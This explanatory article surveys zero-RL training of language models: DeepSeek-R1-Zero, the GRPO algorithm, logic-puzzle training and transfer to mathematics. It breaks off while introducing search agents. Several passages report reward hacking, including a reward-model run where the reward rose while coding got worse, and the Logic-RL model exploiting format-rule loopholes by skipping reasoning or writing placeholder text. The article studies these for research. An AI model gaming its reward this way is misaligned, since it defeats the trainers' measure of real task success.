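# Zero-RL beyond mathematics: search agents, logic puzzles, vision-language models and general domains

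## What zero-RL is and what it needs

Zero-RL uses reinforcement learning alone to train a language model to reason, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The name comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025 after training it on problems whose answers a program can check. Other groups soon tried the same method on logic puzzles, web search, questions about images, academic subjects and open-ended writing.

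Training a language model usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text, and may or may not answer a question put to it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of requests and good responses until it produces similar responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable, so developers don't need to supply example responses. Until 2025, developers usually ran supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and the scores often came from a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict human preferences. Zero-RL skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement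 learning directly to the base model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on 22 January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. In that version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would confine the model to human patterns of reasoning. Written solutions also tend to omit the checking and backtracking that went into finding them.

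The model was prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and then its answer inside another, with no other constraint on the content. The score combined two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if not. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with the stored reference answer, and for code, it ran the solution against test cases. The format reward was for using the tags, and neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

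DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on more than the mathematics and coding it is known for. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues list the reinforcement learning data as 26,000 mathematics prompts, 17,000 coding prompts, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, including ciphers and zebra puzzles. A program can check the answers to all of these. The team excluded mathematical proofs because there was no dependable way to grade them automatically.

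Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The run took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

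DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one response, which Guo and colleagues attribute to pretraining data mostly in those two languages. The model scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with a supervised warm-up on a few thousand readable examples followed by more rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning. That model scored 83.3% on IF-Eval. The warm-up hurt performance on AIME, at least at first, and an early checkpoint of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 59.0%. The finished model still scored lower than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). DeepSeek-R1 is not a zero-RL model, although many papers use "R1-style" to describe the zero recipe.

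### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A step starts with a batch of questions, 32 in this case. For each question the current model produces a group of rollouts, that is, complete attempts at an answer; DeepSeek sampled 16, which makes 512 attempts per step. The checker gives every rollout a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

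Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 rollouts in a group of 8 are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a correct rollout is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training can distinguish useful steps from useless ones only over many rollouts.

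DeepSeek generated rollouts in large batches and made 16 updates on each batch, so after the first update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio of the output's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. To keep the updates from becoming too large, GRPO also clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once the ratio reaches the upper limit for a good rollout, or the lower limit for a bad one, the objective becomes flat and that rollout no longer affects the updates. Guo and colleagues found that a small ε cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a large one risks instability. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, they set ε to 10, which allows the ratio to rise to 11 and sets no effective lower limit.

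The other device is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trainer keeps a frozen reference copy of the model and subtracts from the objective a penalty that grows as the current model moves away from that copy. For a given output, the penalty is x − log x − 1, where x is the output's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted overall.

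Some groups drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it mainly served to keep outputs similar to a learned reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for such text. A rule that compares answers is equally accurate for unusual text, so the penalty is less necessary. This argument holds for exact checkers but is weaker for learned judges.

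GRPO resembles an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses the same clipped ratio but calculates advantages differently. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partly written response what reward it will earn. This is hard with long chains of reasoning because the model may later retract what it has written. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual default setting but nearly caught up after they tuned one parameter. The case for GRPO is therefore more that it is convenient and needs fewer computing resources than that it can reach better results.

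One of GRPO's own faults affects how to read almost every training curve in this field. The original algorithm divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, so the advantages in the example above become +0.75 and −0.25. On a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from Qwen2.5, part of Alibaba's family of open models, it made incorrect responses substantially shorter and kept the accuracy.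 Dividing by length causes some of the growth in response length that researchers often present as a sign that reasoning has emerged.

### The base model must sometimes succeed

Suppose all 8 rollouts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) Nothing remains in the update except the KL penalty, which only pulls the model back towards its reference copy. A group in which all 8 succeed is equally useless. Learning happens only where a group contains both successes and failures, and for a hard task the chance of that falls off quickly:

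| Success rate per rollout | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

At a success rate of 1%, a trainer who samples groups of 8 wastes about 92% of the computation. The rare successes do carry more weight, since a single correct rollout among 8 has an advantage of +2.65. A format reward can hide the problem. If all 8 answers are wrong but 4 of them use the right tags, those 4 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so the reward rises while the model learns only the format.

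In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) built a task to study this failure in isolation. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. The difficulty depends on the number and length of the branches, and outside knowledge doesn't help. With ten branches of length ten, their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path.

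They then trained it with four algorithms. One was plain Dr. GRPO, and the other three had features that ought to help when rewards are scarce. VinePPO scores each intermediate step by sampling several continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. Rewarding Progress does something similar but uses a different model, the prover, to write the continuations. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one answer right in N attempts, which favours variety. All four finished with a success rate of zero. VinePPO failed because, when no continuation ever succeeds, every step has a value of zero before and after, so no step earns a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Rewarding Progress with better provers, which could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These produced a signal for at least half of the steps, but the model still failed and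 often fell into repeating characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model they were meant to guide.

Changing the training data worked where the algorithms had not. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of length five, plain Dr. GRPO learned the easy graphs and then the hard ones. Other easy graphs did not have this effect. With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. In both cases the training reward stuck near 0.5 because the model had mastered only the easy half of the data. Training on an equal mixture of all these graphs also succeeded, which is useful when the right difficulty is not known in advance.

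The experiment used one artificial task and one small model. The model was instruction-tuned, so this is not strictly zero-RL, but the advantage is calculated the same way whatever model training starts from. Whether a model "never" succeeds also depends on how many attempts it gets. At DeepSeek's 512 rollouts a step, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a success about every 20 steps, which might be enough for a long training run to make progress.

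Results in mathematics also suggest that a base model needs some existing competence in the task, and that more parameters are one way to provide it. Guo and colleagues report that their early attempts with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. They therefore recommend large base models. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because their supplement also describes a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model whose pretraining concentrated on mathematics. After about 10,000 updates, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, but improved it far more after further pretraining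 on mathematical text.

The first question about any new domain is whether the base model can already do some of the tasks. A base model can solve some school mathematics because its pretraining text contained a lot of it, but that text may have contained far fewer examples of issuing search queries.

### The reward must track success

The advantage depends only on the rewards, so the rest of the algorithm cannot detect a checker's mistakes. Suppose one of the 2 correct rollouts in the earlier group of 8 gives the answer as 0.5 where the reference answer is 1/2, and a crude string comparison rejects it. The other correct rollout now has an advantage of +2.65. The rejected one has −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, and the update makes it less likely. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm. That answer gets the full positive advantage, and if there is an easy way to produce such answers,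 training will make it more common at every step.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models invite reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement at the task. When they trained against a helpfulness model, the reward went up while performance on programming problems went down. In their experience, fixed rules were robust, as was a language model that compares a short answer with a known correct one. They had neither kind of checker for writing and other open-ended tasks, and they describe extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks as an open problem.

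The two requirements can conflict. An exact checker is easiest to build for tasks with a narrow answer format, but a base model that has never seen the format may fail every time. A more lenient judge will reward more answers, including some that are wrong.

### What counts as zero

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a comparison of zero-RL across open base models from several families, defines the method as reinforcement learning directly from the base model without prior supervised fine-tuning. Many papers that advertise an R1-style method do not meet this definition. They start from an instruction-tuned model, often because it already follows the required format. Their results may be good evidence about reinforcement learning, but they do little to show that a model can do without worked examples, because the developers of the starting model had already trained it on many.

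A model that its developers call "base" may already behave somewhat like a fine-tuned one. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, which makes it nearly a pure base model in this respect. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, as supervised fine-tuning data does, but they infer this from the models' behaviour and have not seen the data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining. Qwen2.5's possible exposure to such data is an important caveat for early zero-RL experiments, most of which used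 these models.

It can also inflate the apparent gain. Without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. With DeepSeek's template, which does not suit it, the same model averaged 7.9%. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, it reached roughly 40% whichever template Liu and colleagues had used. An experimenter who measured only from the templated starting point would report an improvement of 32 points, of which about 25 did no more than restore what the template had broken. (Whether the pretraining data also contained the test questions themselves is a separate worry.)

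DeepSeek-V3-Base is not a clean starting point either. Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately add synthetic data to its pretraining, but that the web pages they collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a large amount of mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that it wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so the training seems more likely to have amplified DeepSeek-R1-Zero's well-known self-corrections than to have created them. The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment is a cleaner test because that model was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have contained output from reasoning models.

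Strictly, "zero" describes what the experimenters did, not what the model had already learned. It helps to check the starting model of every experiment before looking at the size of the gain. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, its instruction-tuned version and a Llama base model of similar size can respond quite differently to the same reward, and a paper's title often does not identify the starting model.

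## Logic puzzles with generated problems and exact checkers

Logic puzzles come close to meeting both of zero-RL's requirements. A trainer can make them easy enough for a base model to solve occasionally, and a program can check the answers. Each type of puzzle needs a generator to produce new puzzles and a verifier to check answers. The generator can produce as many puzzles as a training run needs, and settings such as the number of people or the size of a grid control their difficulty. A puzzle's text contains every relevant rule, so a program can prove an answer correct without a handwritten reference answer.

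### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people, in which Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight", and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave".

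Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her statement is then true, so Oliver is a knave. Oliver's statement joins two claims with "if and only if", so it is true when both claims are true or both are false. Here both are false, since Oliver is not a knight and Zoey is not a knave. His statement is therefore true, which is impossible for a knave, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is then false, which makes Oliver a knight. Both claims in his statement are now true, so the statement is true, as a knight's must be.

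A program can reach the same result by trying every combination:

| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | No |
| Knight | Knave | True | True | No |
| Knave | Knight | False | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No |

A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ combinations of roles, which is only 256 for eight people. If exactly one combination is consistent, the program can store it as the answer. During training, the verifier extracts the names and roles from the model's response and compares them with the stored answer. Random guessing succeeds about once in 8 attempts with three people and once in 128 with seven, so lucky guesses earn rewards mainly on small puzzles.

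Checking that each puzzle has only one solution is worthwhile. *SymStep* (2026) checked its logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver matches people to attributes, and found two with two valid solutions each. A verifier that compared answers with a single stored solution would have penalised some correct answers.

### Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia and the investment firm Ubiquant, published their experiment in February 2025. They generated fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them for 3,600 steps. The main run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model, so it was not strictly zero-RL. They also trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model, with almost identical reward and accuracy curves. The base model's responses grew longer faster, but they chose the instruction-tuned model because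 it stayed slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5 base models already tend to answer questions, so this comparison may understate what instruction tuning would add to a different model family.

The algorithm was a modified version of REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no second network to predict rewards. A response in the correct format earned +1 and any other response −1. The answer earned +2 if it matched the stored solution, −1.5 if it did not, and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. A well-formatted response therefore scored 3 in total if its answer was right and −0.5 if it was wrong, even if it identified six of seven people correctly.

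Early versions of the format rule had loopholes that the model exploited. Xie and colleagues list the faults separately from the rules they added; the table pairs them by what each rule requires.

| What the model did | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Answered without a reasoning section | Each tag must appear exactly once |
| Returned to reasoning after giving an answer | Tags must appear once each, in the right order |
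| Guessed repeatedly without working anything out | The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Repeated the question, or wrote "thinking process here" | The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract |
| Added irrelevant text to the answer | The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract |
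| Gave the right answer in a form the program could not read | The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract |

The last fault is hardly reward hacking, since it lowers the model's reward. Most of the others let the model skip the reasoning the trainers wanted but don't get a wrong answer accepted. Xie and colleagues call the final system "nearly unhackable", which seems fair for the answer check. They do not explain how a program recognises genuine reasoning, which is much harder to check than the order of tags.

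The accuracies below are by number of people. Puzzles with two and eight people were not part of the training data.

| People | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | The same after Logic-RL | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
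| 7 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Training raised the average from 0.19 to 0.89, above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this special training. The 0.67 on eight-person puzzles is more informative, because those puzzles were larger than any the model had trained on. The base model solved a third of the three-person test puzzles but none of the six-person or seven-person ones, which suggests it could learn because the easier puzzles in the mixture supplied rewards from the beginning. Presenting the puzzles in order of size instead of mixing them made little difference.

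With so few puzzles, the model might memorise the answers, since 3,600 steps at 8 puzzles a batch show it each puzzle about six times. Xie and colleagues tested for this by reordering the statements in training puzzles or changing one of them. If Zoey says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight" instead, both are knaves, so a model that had memorised the old answer would fail. Their memorisation score is the accuracy on the original puzzles multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after the change. A model that solves 90% of the originals and gets a fifth of those wrong after the change scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy with little or no increase in this score. Fine-tuning on the starting model's own shortest correct responses raised the score quickly and barely improved test accuracy.

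DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when the model seemed suddenly to start reconsidering its own reasoning. Xie and colleagues looked for one by counting words such as "check" and "verify" over the first 1,800 training steps. These words became steadily more common, with no sudden jump. The model was already reflecting on its answers and exploring alternatives by step 10, probably too early for the training to have created those habits. The average response grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens in the first 1,000 steps, but longer responses did not reliably mean better reasoning. In a separate comparison, one run became more accurate as its responses got shorter, while another produced longer responses without improving.

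The choice of algorithm also affects puzzle scores. Of the three algorithms Xie and colleagues compared, PPO was the most accurate but much slower than REINFORCE++, and GRPO was the weakest. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, trace one weakness of GRPO to the large influence of unlikely tokens on its updates. A token with probability p contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to 1 − p, so a token with a probability of 0.1 contributes about nine times as much as one with a probability of 0.9. They reduced the weight of unlikely tokens and updated them separately from likely ones. Together, these changes improved on plain GRPO's knights-and-knaves result by 46.2% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A low score after training may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the model or the data.

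### Countdown, and what the base model brings

Countdown is a number game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A puzzle may have many solutions, so the verifier evaluates the proposed expression instead of comparing it with a stored solution. It must also enforce the rules about which numbers to use. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32, but it is valid only if the player may leave out the 30.

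TinyZero, a project led by the Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan, applied zero-RL to this game in January 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the team started from a base model and used a reward based on the correct result. Pan said that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and verify them. The $30 cost was for one narrow game, so it is not directly comparable to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's $202,000.

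Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) used TinyZero's code to study why this training works for some models and not others. They trained two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with PPO for 250 steps and 4 rollouts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low accuracy. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate from around step 30, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%.

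They suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that Llama lacked, and looked for four of them:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that fails;
- setting subgoals;
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Another language model classified the responses. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked. This matters because training cannot reward a behavior that a model never shows.

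To test whether the habits were the cause, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on small sets of Countdown solutions before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, and the combination of habits varied between sets. After priming with sets that included backtracking, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Sets with an empty reasoning section, or one padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Solutions with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones.

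Priming is a supervised warm-up, so the primed runs are not zero-RL. Another experiment came closer to changing the base model itself. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the four habits, had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama to Qwen's level. Llama improved little after pretraining on a control set made from pages with few of the habits. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets in the same question-and-answer format, so neither the format nor the rewriting model explains the difference.

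This is good evidence that habits in the pretraining text affect what reinforcement learning can do, at least for two small models on one game. It doesn't show that these four habits are the right ones for other tasks. In the experiment with all four habits, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a trainer should not choose the habits by hand. In their method, a teacher model studies a student's failed attempts, writes instructions for avoiding such failures, and uses those instructions to generate varied examples for the warm-up. They report better results after reinforcement learning on knights and knaves and on school mathematics. They also argue that clipping and the KL penalty make it hard for a model to discover new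 patterns of reasoning during training, which would make the starting point even more important.

### Larger collections

A model trained on one type of puzzle may learn tricks that work only on that type, so several groups built collections with dozens of puzzle generators. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper. It caps difficulty at the level where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could still solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. Its training runs are zero-RL in the strict sense because they start from Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. A response earned a reward of 1 if both its format and its answer were right, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on new puzzles of the same types rose from 2.8% to 44.4% for the smaller model and, on a harder set, from 1.6% to 52.9% for the larger one.

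*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) offers 36 tasks in seven categories. According to ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata* project page, training begins with fine-tuning on high-quality solutions to puzzles and mathematics problems, so the 32-billion-parameter model is not zero-RL. The model beat o1 and a high-effort setting of o3-mini on the team's own puzzle benchmark. It also scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI, a test of finding the rule behind coloured grids, but only 0.6% on the harder ARC-AGI 2. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, and its training runs start from instruction-tuned models.

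| Experiment | Types of puzzle or task | Starting model | Strict zero-RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logic-RL* | 1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Only the comparison run from the base model |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1 | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B base | Yes, except for the primed runs |
| *SynLogic* | 35 | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base | Yes |
| *Enigmata* | 36 | Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on solutions first | No |
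| *REASONING GYM* | Over 100 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | No |

Later collections, such as *RLVE* (2025) with 400 environments, are larger still. But generators and verifiers can have bugs, and later users found several in Enigmata. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verifiers for two tasks, a grid puzzle called light up and a navigation task, accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid. Its researchers also removed the crosswords, which a program had assembled with made-up filler letters. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) left out 6 of the 36 generators because they had no difficulty setting, although the Enigmata team had said that every task had controllable difficulty.

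Generated puzzles also leave out much of what people call puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects 23,777 puzzles that people wrote for Puzzling Stack Exchange, many of which need general knowledge and lateral thinking. No generator produces these, and for the evaluation sets a language model had to extract the reference answers from the answers that the puzzles' authors had accepted. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255, and all nine models tested failed on the same 17.

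### Transfer to mathematics

*Logic-RL* reports that training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved the model's accuracy in mathematics. The relative gains were 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on easier problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Xie and colleagues show the underlying accuracies only as plotted curves. Liu, Fan and colleagues measured 6.3% on AIME 2024 for a related model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the starting model in *Logic-RL* was similar, a 125% gain would raise its accuracy to about 14%, or from roughly one correct answer on a 15-question paper to two.

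A test this small can show that training on puzzles without any mathematics need not harm mathematical performance and may improve it, but it can't identify what carried over. The model might have learned to reason by cases, or only to write longer responses and state its answer clearly. A run that rewarded only the format would help distinguish these possibilities. Xie and colleagues caution that their data are small in scale and that wider generalisation remains to be tested.

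The absolute scores from *SynLogic*, whose models also trained on puzzles alone, make the size of the effect clearer:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.3% | 64.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| 7B base after puzzle training | 10.0% | 71.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 4.5% | 68.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.0% | 82.2% | 57.5% |
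| 32B base after puzzle training | 19.6% | 82.0% | 57.5% |

The gains over the base models look large, but some of the improvement may have little to do with logic, because a base model can lose marks by presenting its answer incorrectly. The instruction-tuned models are a stricter comparison. Against them, the puzzle-trained models do better on AIME, are equal or one question ahead on AMC, and do no better on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 19.6% on AIME, nearly twice the score of its instruction-tuned counterpart, which is the best evidence here that more than formatting carried over from the puzzles to mathematics.

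Puzzles improve mathematics scores less when a model also trains on mathematics. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics and code, with and without puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding puzzles raised the score on BBEH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, from 18.5% to 28.6%, but raised the AIME score only from 34.5% to 35.8%, less than half a question out of 30. In a smaller experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well in mathematics when puzzles replaced roughly half of its mathematics problems. Replacing mathematics problems may be the more practical benefit, because new puzzles take almost no effort to produce.

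Stojanovski and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games raised its accuracy on generated algebra problems from 23.8% to 45.6%, a large transfer from puzzles to mathematics. Their test on established benchmarks provides little evidence about puzzles, because it used models trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry. In that test, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, both gained 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. As with Countdown, the benefit depended heavily on the model family, so results from Qwen alone are weak evidence about models in general.

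The main *Enigmata* model was also trained on mathematics problems, so its maths results cannot isolate the effect of puzzles. Better evidence comes from Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger ByteDance model with 200 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report that adding their puzzles to its training data improved its results on AIME and GPQA Diamond. This suggests that puzzles can help a strong reasoning model, but not that a base model could learn mathematics from them.

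### Puzzles the model never solves

Making tasks easier does not always help a model that earns no rewards. Liu, Fan and colleagues made every SynLogic task easier for their 7-billion-parameter model, but eight of the 35, including Minesweeper and object counting, stayed at zero accuracy throughout training, so they removed them. The 32-billion-parameter model improved across the whole set, even at the harder settings. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on other games raised accuracy on a held-out game from 0 to 3.3%, which is one or two problems in a test of 50.

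Partial credit can help a model start learning tasks it never fully solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks with several test cases each, on which no attempt by the starting model passed every test. Rewarding only a full pass failed, as the zero-gradient problem would predict. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with full passes still below 0.01%. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the model fully solved less than 1% of the problems, and then it suddenly found a strategy that worked. No such jump appeared in *Logic-RL*, perhaps because its model could already solve 40% of three-person puzzles at the start.

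*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such successes are new abilities: some researchers find that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely, and others find gains beyond the base model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which covers training without reference answers, follows 3,795 problems that a model failed in all of its first eight attempts. The model solved about 65% of them at least once during training. But a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will often fail eight times in a row, so it may have been able to solve many of these problems from the start.

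*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies zero-RL to a model with a trillion parameters, uses a more demanding test by tracking the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. The researchers conclude that training first uncovers latent abilities from pretraining and then makes the model use them more reliably. The early rise suggests that training did more than change how often the model gave answers that were already common, although even 1,024 attempts can miss a very rare solution.

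## How a language model learns to use a search engine

Unlike a logic puzzle, a question about the world usually doesn't contain all the facts needed to answer it. The model may never have memorised the missing facts, or they may have changed since its pretraining. A search engine can supply them if the model can decide when to search and what to search for. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program instead searches once, using the user's question as the query, and adds the results to the prompt. This works poorly when answering the question takes a second search whose query depends on the results of the first.

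Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to search, but it requires many examples of complete, good searches, which are expensive to collect. Gradients don't pass through a search engine, so developers can't train it and the model together as one network. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the final answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) showed that such a score was enough to teach base models to search. It used no example searches, and its reward only compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, both short strings.

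### The search loop

The prompt in *Search-R1* is one paragraph long. It tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags whenever it gets new information, to put a query inside a second pair if it lacks knowledge, and to put a short answer inside a third pair when it is ready. A program adds the search results inside a fourth pair. The prompt doesn't recommend planning or checking, and it doesn't describe which questions need a search. The team left out such advice to see which habits the training produced.

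During a rollout, the program runs a loop:

1. The model generates text until it closes a query, closes an answer or stops.
2. If it has written a query, the program retrieves three passages, inserts them after the query and lets the model continue from the whole text.
3. If it has written an answer, the rollout ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.

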